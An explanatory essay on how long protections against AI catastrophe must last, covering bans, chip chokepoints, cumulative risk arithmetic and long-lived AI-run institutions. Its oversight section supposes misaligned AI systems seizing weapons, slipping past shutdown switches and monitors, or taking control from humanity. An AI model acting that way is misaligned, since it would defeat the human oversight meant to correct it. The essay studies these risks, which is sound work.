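# How long protections against AI catastrophe must last

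## The question of permanent and temporary protection

In the literature on existential risk, an AI catastrophe is a disaster caused by artificial intelligence from which humanity never recovers. The clearest example is human extinction. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) gave the field much of its vocabulary, described two others in an interview with Andy Fitch. One is a collapse that leaves people as foragers forever, and the other is a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and humanity can never escape it. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies the futures in which humanity survives the threat from extremely powerful AI. It counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice as failures to survive. It does not count a world in which AI systems hold political control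 but people keep considerable freedom in their private lives.

Four routes to catastrophe come up most often. Misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with human interests, could become capable enough to take control of the future from people, much as people took it from chimpanzees. A terrorist group or other people could misuse AI to carry out large cyberattacks or develop new biological weapons. Conflict between states becomes more likely if AI weakens deterrence and rewards whoever strikes first. Concentration of power becomes more likely if a small group can use AI for surveillance, propaganda and policing on a scale that no opposition can resist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list all four in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.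 They consider misalignment the gravest because they think humanity could probably survive the others.

Most safeguards block only one route to AI catastrophe. A method that makes AI systems obedient, for example, does not stop a terrorist from using an obedient system. A common-mode defeater (defeater for short) is a single condition that blocks every route for as long as it holds. The term parallels "common-mode failure" in engineering, where one fault disables several safeguards together. If AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, for instance, it matters much less who controls it or what goals it has. But such a condition may end, and people who agree on its value can still disagree about whether it must last permanently or only for a time.

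### Four kinds of defeater

A capability plateau is a halt in the growth of AI abilities because the science proves too hard. Cappelen and colleagues call this a technical plateau, but only if AI stays too weak to destroy humanity, whether in the hands of terrorists or as a rogue system. A plateau at human-level ability might not qualify, because millions of such systems, in charge of much of the economy and of weapons, could threaten humanity without any superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task). In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues add that a plateau would also fall outside the definition if fairly weak systems drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years. How long a plateau lasts depends on its cause. A limit set by nature is permanent, but a plateau caused by a missing idea ends once somebody has the idea. Sceptics about AI progress commonly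 point to a shortage of human-written training data, or argue that larger language models will never learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues think such obstacles may matter more over the next few decades than over millennia.

A coordination regime holds AI below the dangerous level by choice. The mildest form in *AI Survival Stories* permits present systems and bans research into stronger ones, but the boundary between the two is unclear and open to dispute. Stricter forms would ban machine learning altogether, or even outlaw programming languages. The MIRI draft is close to the mild end. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training, forbid some research and inspect for violations. Such a regime lasts as long as every party able to build dangerous AI either wants to keep it or cannot escape its enforcement. Partial versions would not last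 long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A chip chokepoint is a step in the chip supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls everyone downstream. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and extremely difficult to manufacture. In principle, using a chokepoint requires fewer willing parties than a worldwide agreement, because those who control the key step can refuse to supply everyone else. A chokepoint stops working if production spreads to many suppliers, or if dangerous AI comes to need far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues expect hardware to spread and supply bottlenecks to loosen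 over time, and they want limits on research partly because better algorithms let fewer chips do the same work. They would also track down chips already sold, because they are concerned with the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if it becomes a small share of the world's total.

A defensive lead is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting it. Defenders who get a flaw-finding AI system first can use that time to repair their software. A lead is the least certain of the four defeaters because it lets dangerous AI exist and relies on the right people, or the right AI systems, staying ahead, while the other three keep dangerous AI from existing or at least from spreading. Scher and colleagues expect AI systems that can attack critical infrastructure to arrive before AI systems have hardened all of it, and they suspect that biological weapons may favour the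 attacker throughout. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested a related possibility to Cappelen and colleagues, in which well-aligned AI systems hold misaligned ones in check. They accepted it as a fifth way to survive, but warned that the misaligned systems might be more capable, or might find humanity easy to destroy even with defenders present. A lead also does little against concentration of power if the party in front is itself the threat. Defenders have to win a new lead with each new capability, so the protection lasts only as long as they keep doing so.

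### Two standards of durability

Cappelen and colleagues judge survival over "a few thousand years", though they note that their arguments can also apply to shorter periods. By this standard, a ban on AI research must protect humanity for thousands of years, so it must be an equilibrium, an arrangement that the parties continue to have reason to keep. They cite as encouraging some technologies that suffered setbacks after accidents, such as airships after the Hindenburg disaster and nuclear power after Three Mile Island, but concede that none of these cases has shaped technology over a thousand years. In their replies, they are no more hopeful about public anger over lost jobs, which in their reading of history has tended to delay automation without stopping it permanently.

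The standard is severe because *AI Survival Stories* is about how humanity reaches the far future, and each means it lists has to be sufficient if all the others fail. Someone who proposes a ban as the whole answer to AI risk does need to explain how it would last for millennia.

Scher and colleagues intend the agreement in their MIRI draft to last until the conditions around AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous. They say it could last decades, but its end depends on developments such as strong controls on misuse and a research field with years of success at aligning AI systems. A treaty with no end date can therefore still be temporary. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's best-known writers, propose a treaty of unlimited duration yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after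 a presumably very long delay.

The thousand-year standard requires the defeater alone to ensure survival, while MIRI's standard requires it to last only until it is no longer needed. Suppose a worldwide ban holds for sixty years and then collapses. It fails the thousand-year standard, whatever happened in the meantime. It meets MIRI's standard if, by then, researchers have learned to build superintelligence safely and governments can keep it out of the wrong hands. If they have spent the sixty years on other things, the old danger returns.

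The arithmetic in *AI Survival Stories* has room for this difference, though not under the heading of a ban. Cappelen and colleagues picture four layers of protection. AI may hit a technical plateau; if it does not, humanity may ban it; if the ban fails, powerful AI may turn out to have goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity (alignment); and if alignment fails, people may still reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems (oversight). Catastrophe requires all four layers to fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each taken on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. With an even chance at every layer this gives:

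0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

The sixty-year ban counts as a layer that is certain to fail, and if it changes nothing else the figure doubles:

0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Now suppose that sixty years of research raise the chance of successful alignment from 50% to 80%:

0.5 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%

The inputs for the sixty-year ban are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much a pause would raise the chance of alignment. With these inputs, though, a ban that provides no permanent protection still cuts the risk by more than half, because it makes the alignment layer more likely to succeed.

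A protection could meet the thousand-year standard and still fail MIRI's. For example, a ban on all computation that held for five thousand years would satisfy Cappelen and colleagues. But it would also rule out most of the research that could make AI safe, so the world might be no closer to managing without the ban when it ended than when it began.

A serious objection to the temporary standard is that it assumes a ban can eventually be lifted safely. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safe AI is a stable state. They argue that developers who have safe systems will go on to build more powerful ones, with no guarantee that those will be safe. If they are right, a ban could never lapse without bringing the danger back, and a protection meant to last decades would have to last millennia. Scher and colleagues partly address this objection. One of their possible conditions for lifting restrictions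 is a single development project under global monitoring, so control over what gets built would continue after the ban ended. They also admit that the agreement may not last as long as it needs to. Leaders could end up weighing the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence first against the risk of dropping the agreement and building it themselves.

### Secure state, state risk and transition risk

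The world can do without a defeater once it reaches a secure state, in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Ord calls this existential security. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), quotes at length from his book on the subject. He separates getting out of immediate danger from setting up lasting safeguards, and compares the two tasks to fighting the latest fire and making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat. After its fire brigade puts out a blaze, a town of wooden houses is safe for the night. It reaches something like a secure state once it has rebuilt in brick, installed a water supply and learned to inspect its chimneys. Small fires still break out in such a town, and Ord likewise does not require zero risk.

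A defeater may lower the risk of an AI catastrophe without keeping it low. While a ban holds, the yearly chance of a catastrophe might be tiny, but if the ban collapses, the danger can return, possibly in a worse form. Only a permanent defeater could amount to a secure state, and even then only with respect to AI.

The remaining two terms, state risk and transition risk, describe how risk relates to time. Bostrom seems to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another. Bostrom called the latter step risk, and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits "transition risk" to Ord. A patient with severe heart disease, an example from Bostrom's 2026 paper, faces both. The untreated disease is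 a state risk because each day carries a small chance of a fatal attack, and these chances add up. Bypass surgery is a transition risk because it carries a much larger chance of death, but the patient faces it only once.

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk among the dangers people create. On that view, the risk lies in first building superintelligence, and a defeater must last until humanity can do so safely. Cappelen and colleagues see something closer to a state risk, arguing that wherever AI systems able to destroy humanity exist, small chances of disaster add up across many systems and years. This helps explain why they think in millennia. If the danger lasts as long as such systems do, surviving the first few years with them does little to ensure long-term survival. Both views can be partly true, since a dangerous transition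 may lead to a world that has its own dangers.

While a defeater postpones superintelligence, other state risks continue, including those from nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and asteroids. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise earlier work on technology and risk for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, further development can lower the danger, either by bringing technical solutions sooner or by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. Their argument concerns technology in general, and a narrow halt on AI would leave most other research free to continue. Still, it implies a drawback to every protection that works by holding technology back, and the drawback grows with the length of the halt.

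Postponing a transition risk does not necessarily reduce it. The size of such a risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, and the EA Forum entry finds no presumption for or against postponement. Bostrom's patient has reason to wait if a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available before his untreated heart kills him.

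## How small yearly risks add up

A world that waits behind a defeater runs risks while it waits, like Bostrom's patient. So does a world that has built dangerous AI and must keep it under control. The risk in any one year may be too small to notice, but over a few thousand years it can add up to near-certain catastrophe.

### Constant risk

Let h be the yearly risk, meaning the chance that catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is 1 − h multiplied by itself T times. When h is small, this is almost exactly

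S(T) = exp(−hT)

where S(T) is the probability of surviving T years and exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − h is very close to −h. Only the product hT matters, so a tenth of the risk for ten times as long leaves the same chance of survival.

The Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction. At that rate, the chance of extinction is about 10% over a century, 63% over 1,000 years and 99.3% over 5,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an EA Forum post, adds that the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be below 1 in 22,000, but considers the long-run figures much too pessimistic to believe.

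By the same formula, keeping the total risk under 10% for 3,000 years requires hT to stay below about 0.105, because exp(−0.105) is about 0.9. The yearly risk must therefore stay below about 1 in 28,500. Longer periods require much lower yearly risks. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) considers Bostrom's scenario in which humanity stays on Earth for another billion years. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century.

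Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out in her reply to *AI Survival Stories* that small risks are also easy to accept one at a time. Each decision to build or deploy a slightly more advanced AI system may add very little to the chance of extinction. A precautionary rule against policies with a significant chance of very serious harm would then permit each decision on its own, though it might forbid all of them together.

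The true value of h is unknown, though the constant-risk formula treats it as known. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. For someone who finds yearly risks of 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances under each rate. After 5,000 years, those chances are 0.7% and 61%, which average 31%, whereas using the average rate of 0.055% would give only 6%. Uncertainty about the rate therefore makes survival over long periods more likely than the average rate implies, although the chance still tends to zero if every candidate rate is constant and above zero.

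### Risk that changes over time

If the risk differs from year to year, the yearly risks add up in the exponent:

S(T) = exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T))

Humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if the sum of all future yearly risks is finite. If the sum grows without limit, the probability of survival shrinks towards zero, however small each year's risk becomes.

Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years. The yearly risks then add up to 0.01 × 50 / ln 2, or about 0.72, so the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−0.72), about 49%. If the risk halves every 10 years instead, the sum is 0.144 and the chance rises to 87%. The risk eventually falls close to zero in both cases, but faster halving means fewer years at high risk. In each case, half of the total risk falls within the first halving period.

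If yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, it falls too slowly to stop the chance of survival from shrinking toward zero. For example, a yearly risk of 1/(100 + t) starts at 1% and falls to 0.5% after 100 years and 0.1% after 900, but the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, like a logarithm. The chance of surviving T years is 100/(100 + T), which is 50% after 100 years, 10% after 900 and 1% after 9,900.

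The finite-sum condition is necessary for survival for ever, but not for survival over a limited period. Suppose one part of the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every 10 years, while another part stays at 1 in 100,000. Survival for ever is then impossible. Over 3,000 years, however, the constant part adds only 0.03 to the sum of the yearly risks, and the chance of survival is still 84%.

Risk can also rise unnoticed. Vredenburgh draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which strike in one abrupt event, and accumulative risks, which weaken society until some shock brings it down. Vredenburgh's example is banking before a financial crisis. Banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system withstood shocks until it reached a tipping point. The spread of AI through government, the economy and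 the armed forces might weaken them in a similar way. A long run of safe years would then be poor evidence that h is low.

### Oversight over thousands of years

Cappelen and colleagues apply the idea that small risks add up to oversight, the last of their four layers of protection. They give three reasons for thinking that oversight will probably fail over millennia.

*Bottlenecking* is the claim that most safety techniques depend on some fallible step, so they leave some risk. A human supervisor may miss an AI system's attempt to seize weapons, a shutdown switch may not work, and the people who write the monitoring code make mistakes.

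*Perfection Barrier* is the claim that survival for thousands of years requires near-perfect safety. Small risks accumulate over that time, and AI systems grow more powerful, so techniques that controlled the old systems may not control the new ones.

*Equilibrium Fluctuation* is the claim that safety will not always stay ahead of danger. Even if AI helps researchers make AI safer, some new capabilities will arrive before anyone knows how to control them. If there are enough of these dangerous periods, one will end in destruction, even if safety is ahead during most of history.

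The first two claims depend on how independent the failures are. Suppose 100 AI systems each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. If they share a design, so that either all fail or none does, the chance is 1%. Cappelen and colleagues recognise this when they say that small risks tend to accumulate if they are "not perfectly correlated". They expect many systems in different places under different kinds of oversight, which makes some independence likely. But risks that are mostly shared accumulate much more slowly than independent ones.

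Independence between the safeguards on a single system, by contrast, lowers the risk. If three safeguards each miss one attack in 100 and fail independently, all three together will miss one in a million. The yearly risk could therefore be below 1 in 28,500 even if each safeguard is fallible. But a capable, hostile system would look for a way past all three at once, so nobody can assume that they would fail independently against it.

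Cappelen and colleagues also consider the hopeful reply that safety work may lower the risk faster than new capabilities raise it. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1%, capabilities raise it by 5% a year and safety work lowers it by 10% a year. The risk then falls by about 5% a year, the yearly risks add up to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and humanity has an 82% chance of surviving forever. If the two rates are swapped, the chance of surviving even fifty years is 11%.

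Equilibrium Fluctuation is their answer to this reply, and its strength depends on whether the dangerous periods become less dangerous over time. If a bad period doubles a risk that is falling by 5% a year, the yearly risks add up to at most 0.4, and the chance of survival stays above 67%. But suppose that every 20 years a new capability brings a fresh 1% chance of catastrophe. Over 3,000 years there are 150 of these episodes, and the chance of surviving them all is 22%. If each episode is half as dangerous as the last, the total risk is only about 2%, however many there are.

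Cappelen and colleagues give a reason to expect the dangerous periods to continue. A perfectly controlled system could probably become much more powerful if developers gave up a little control, and they think developers will eventually find that trade too tempting. New episodes are therefore likely, at least where developers remain free to make the trade. But the episodes may become less dangerous over time, and the case against oversight over millennia is incomplete unless that possibility is ruled out.

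### The time of perils

Thorstad has used similar arithmetic to attack a common view about existential risk. Many people who work on the subject believe that the risk this century is high, and also that reducing it has astronomical value because so many future lives are at stake. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that the first belief tends to undermine the second. His later paper *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model in which each century has value v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future beyond the present century is

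v(1 − r)/r

A risk of 20% per century makes that future worth only four centuries. A risk of 0.1% makes it worth 999.

In this model, removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, because the old risk returns in the next. Removing it for N centuries is worth N centuries. A temporary defeater that left the later danger unchanged would therefore be worth as much as the time it lasted.

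Reducing risk now can be worth far more if humanity is in what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls a time of perils. In such a period, people have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to manage it. If they survive, the future is much safer. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, if the risk stays at 20% in each remaining century of the perilous period. Values are given as multiples of the value of the present century.

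| Risk per century after the perilous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | Period lasts 10 centuries | Period lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk now is very valuable only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend with a person who faces it for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on safety, because he will probably live a long life if he survives the weekend. The second will almost certainly die during the year, whatever precautions he takes on the first day.

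Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. If new technology is what makes the present dangerous, still more powerful technology might make the future worse. He finds the usual grounds for hope too weak:

- Greater wisdom might include more unity between countries. But even for a country with only 5% of the world's population, unifying the world would make existential safety at most twenty times as important to the government in charge. For China or India, each with over 15%, the factor would be less than seven. He thinks a fall of the required size would take far more.
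- Growing wealth might lead societies to spend more on safety, as in an early model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the main source is technology. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it.
- Space settlement would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 this century, against 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. Thorstad sees no reason why a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth would fail against a few colonists on Mars.

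In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk. This is one of the most important possibilities for a discussion of AI.

One answer to Thorstad is that much of the present danger is transition risk, which his model treats as if it came back every century. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this objection about superintelligence. Suppose that each year brings a 1% chance that somebody builds it for the first time, and a 20% chance that the attempt ends in catastrophe. The risk in the first year is 0.2%, and if it stayed at that rate, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years would be 86%. But if the danger ends once humanity has come through the transition, the total can't exceed 20%. Superintelligence may also be impossible,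 according to the post, in which case it is impossible in every year and the risk doesn't add up over time. The objection is weaker if some risk persists after the transition, which is possible according to the post.

Another answer is that even a modest credence in a large fall in risk is enough. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that a 1% chance of an enormous future gives the future enormous expected value, even if the other 99% of the probability is on models in which little is at stake. Thorstad had called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive", and Chappell replies that an inconclusive argument can still justify a credence of 1%. The post on superintelligence suggests a higher chance, 5% or 10%, that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, but calls this a subjective judgement.

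Thorstad (2025) answers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that even a 1% probability for the time of perils hypothesis needs an argument. The hypothesis combines four claims: that risk is now very high, perhaps 10–20% this century; that it will drop within a few centuries; that it will fall at least ten-thousandfold; and that it will then stay low for a million years or longer, without exception. Each added claim makes the hypothesis less probable, and Thorstad thinks the default probability of such a combination is tiny. He adds that anyone can invent scenarios with huge stakes, such as a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever. Chappell replied in a comment on the post that the carol scenario is far less credible than the time of perils, and that he had used the 1% only to illustrate a point about how expected value works.

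The exchange is partly about how fast the risk has to fall. A commenter on Chappell's post, tobycrisford, at first objected that anyone who expects a very long future must give absurdly low probabilities to extinction in distant centuries. He withdrew the objection after working through a case where the risk falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of centuries survived. The risk then falls too slowly for humanity to survive forever, but the expected length of the future is still infinite because the small chances of extremely long survival add up without limit.

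This result shows that expected value can be high even when long-term survival is unlikely. A 1% chance that the risk will fall may justify a great deal of work to reduce it, but it offers little reassurance about survival. If the risk otherwise stays at 20% per century, a 1% chance of an immediate and complete fall leaves humanity with only about a 1% chance of lasting 3,000 years. A defeater can make long-term survival likely only if the fall in risk is itself likely.

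However, a much smaller drop in risk than the one Thorstad disputes could be enough. A 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years would require the risk to fall from 20% to about 0.35% per century, nearly sixtyfold. Even a twentyfold drop, to 1% per century, would give a 74% chance.

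## What a secure end state would consist of

A temporary defeater is worth most if people use the time to reach a secure state. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then hold a "long reflection" on what sort of future it wants, and only then set about achieving it. Reaching existential security involves both preserving humanity's potential, which he compares to fighting a fire, and protecting it, which he compares to preventing the next one. People can work on both at once.

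For AI, preserving potential means getting through the next few decades without anyone building a system that causes a catastrophe. Any of the four defeaters would achieve that while it held. Protecting potential is harder, because the risk has to stay low after the defeater ends and, over a very long future, has to keep falling or be extremely small. Ord thinks a constant amount of effort might be enough. Some work, such as founding institutions that watch for new dangers, lowers the risk in many centuries at once, and new dangers may stop appearing if technology reaches a limit. People today also don't have to foresee every future risk, as long as later generations take each one seriously when it appears.

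A good end state keeps the risk low and also leaves people able to change course. The long reflection requires this ability, because even in a safe world, people could not act on what they learned by reflecting if the world's values were already fixed for ever. Some of the candidates are much better at keeping the risk low than at leaving people able to change course.

### Aligned AI and strong defences

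Researchers might find alignment methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable. Each new system would then be about as safe as the last, and nobody would have to limit progress. To maintain this end state, every developer would have to keep using the methods. Scher and colleagues doubt that the field is close to finding such methods. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

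Some AI companies hope to have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones are more dangerous to build. The early systems would also have to be aligned already, or developers would need a way to get useful work out of misaligned ones.

Aligned AI could also guard against misaligned AI, as Leonard Dung suggested. This would keep the risk low even if some developers ignored the alignment methods, as long as the aligned systems stayed stronger or far more numerous than the misaligned ones. The aligned systems would do most of the work of maintaining this protection, but someone would have to decide what they protect and whose orders they follow.

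Scher and colleagues argue that solving alignment would not be enough for a secure end state. Even if researchers solved it quickly, they say, governments would probably want at least several years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and concentration of power. On the present course, they expect a private company, perhaps with government help, to build the first superintelligence, leaving between one and ten people in control of it. An optimist can answer that an aligned superintelligence would help solve these problems too, and faster than people could.

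Whether an aligned AI system would help depends on whom or what it is aligned with. A system that follows orders serves whoever gains control of it first, and that person might use it to seize power. A system that acts on fixed values and refuses orders is harder to misuse, but its makers must get the values right before they switch it on, which is too early for a long reflection. In principle, the system could answer to a council that represents the public, but the council would have to exist and be safe from a coup before the system exists.

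People do not need to solve every problem on the list by that point. A society can recover from mass unemployment, but perhaps not from a dictatorship that has superintelligence. Besides alignment, the minimum seems to be secure control over who commands the most powerful systems and who can use AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

Defences that make attacks fail would reduce the need for such control. If software had no flaws to exploit, and air filters and vaccines could stop any engineered virus, it would matter less what terrorists or rogue AI systems attempted. Everyone with something to protect would have to maintain these defences. However, Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would bring at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against, and mention advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation.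 One such technology would be enough to defeat the defences, because attackers can choose their weapon. Defences alone could provide security only if technology reached a limit and defenders could stop every attack possible within that limit. Until then, somebody would have to prevent attackers from getting the technologies that defences can't stop.

### Institutions that last for millions of years

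That task could fall to an institution able to enforce limits indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make such institutions possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI systems and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its purpose for at least millions of years. The purpose could be almost anything, and one of their examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

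Finnveden and colleagues begin with why past governments did not last. Foreign powers invaded, rulers died and their successors had other ideas, new technology changed what people valued, or the army joined a revolt. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. A world institution would have no foreign enemies, and AI systems aligned with its purpose would not die of old age or rebel. They concede that it is unclear how much ageing matters, citing an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

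The institution must also preserve an understanding of its purpose. People who read a written constitution later have to guess what its writers would have thought about cases they never imagined. An AI system could store a detailed understanding of the purpose and answer questions about it. Computers can keep such a record almost free of errors by comparing copies. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt between checks, and the copies fail independently. With three copies, a majority will be corrupt at about one check in 3,400, and with five copies, at about one in 100,000. One earthquake could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

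Perfect storage does not stop an AI system from changing its goals as it learns about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. For a hard question, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and have them compare their answers. It could also reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. An institution that was extremely afraid of change could even halt philosophy and technological progress to prevent questions that its original values could not settle.

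Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside attack solid, but are less sure about alignment and changing goals because they cannot rule out every way goals might shift. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. Other proponents of the idea have been cautious too. *Weak point in "most important century"*, in which a blogger assesses their own series on the importance of this century, counts lock-in, the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, among the series' weakest points and calls its main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

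The institution would not have to be permanent from the start, because its founders could make it stable for a few decades and use that time to make it stable for a few centuries. Finnveden and colleagues also think alignment would be easier for such an institution than for competing companies. It would need only human-level AI, and it could run slow and expensive safety checks because it could stop everyone else from using cheaper, unsafe systems.

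The kind of institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would, however, need AGI, and the MIRI draft is meant to halt progress before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research. A world that kept to the MIRI agreement would therefore have to rely on ordinary human institutions to maintain its ban. It could have an AGI-based institution only after taking some of the risk that the ban is meant to prevent.

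The main objection to extreme stability is that it preserves mistakes. An institution that treats every departure from its founders' values as a fault will resist moral progress, and one founded by slave-owners might still be defending slavery. A single world institution would also have no neighbours to learn from. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.

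A very stable institution could itself be the catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a global dictatorship that advanced technology makes almost impossible to overthrow. She counts its takeover as an existential catastrophe even if it has a 1% chance of falling. Such a regime might prevent extinction very well and call itself a secure state.

Finnveden and colleagues recognise this danger. They suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They add that some stability may be necessary to stop a later group from imposing bad values for ever. This is probably the most attractive version of the idea, and it best fits Ord's long reflection. But it makes the approved sources of change extremely valuable to control, because a faction that decided who could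 vote, or what voters were allowed to hear, would control the only way of correcting the institution.

### A ban as the end state

A permanent ban on superintelligence would avoid the need to align it or to decide who commands it. The risk would stay low because nobody would have the dangerous systems, and governments in every generation would have to maintain the ban. Some supporters see no reason ever to lift it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, launched a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own announcement, quotes signatories including the actor Stephen Fry, who sees "simply no need" for superintelligence, and the historian Yuval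 Noah Harari, who calls it completely unnecessary and would rather have controllable AI tools that help people now.

A permanent ban would also give up whatever good superintelligence could do, and the loss might be very large. Greaves discusses the term "existential eucatastrophe", which Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Her possible future examples include friendly advanced AI and the settlement of space. She notes that never settling space might not count as a catastrophe, because it is not an event, but that an event that made settlement much less likely could. By the same reasoning, a ban that nobody could ever lift might be a catastrophe if superintelligence would have gone well.

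That worry does not apply to a ban that each generation is free to lift, even if none does. Such a ban keeps the choice open, as the long reflection requires, but people need some way to decide when lifting it is safe.

### Conditions for lifting a ban

Scher and colleagues list four conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions in the MIRI draft:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over a period of years, of solving problems related to alignment.
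- There is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and stop dangerous AI from spreading.
- A globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

They leave the details open, and think world leaders may want to add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power and relations between states.

The draft articles on revision and duration contain none of these conditions. Under them, the agreement's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would hold a review conference every three years and could amend the agreement by consensus. Other countries could only recommend changes. At first, either power could therefore keep the restrictions in place whatever the evidence, and the two could agree to lift them without meeting any condition. A country that withdrew would have to give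 twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, so withdrawal is not meant as a way to resume development.

Outsiders could check the first condition by examining the research record, but the record might cover the wrong systems. The MIRI draft would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Researchers could still study larger models that already existed, but not superintelligence. If the hardest problems appear only at much higher levels of ability, as Scher and colleagues expect, even decades of success with weaker models would provide little evidence about those problems.

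A track record also has to be very long to rule out rare failures. A method that fails on one problem in 100 still has a 5% chance of solving 300 in a row. To be 95% confident that a method fails on fewer than one problem in 10,000, researchers would need to see it solve about 30,000 in a row, and those problems would have to be typical of the ones superintelligence would pose.

Surveys could measure expert consensus. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A treaty could require that figure to fall below some level, but it would still only reflect what experts believe, and they might share a mistake. Misuse controls are easier to test because inspectors can hire people to try to get round them. Anyone could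 confirm that a joint project exists, but whether it is cautious enough is a matter of judgement.

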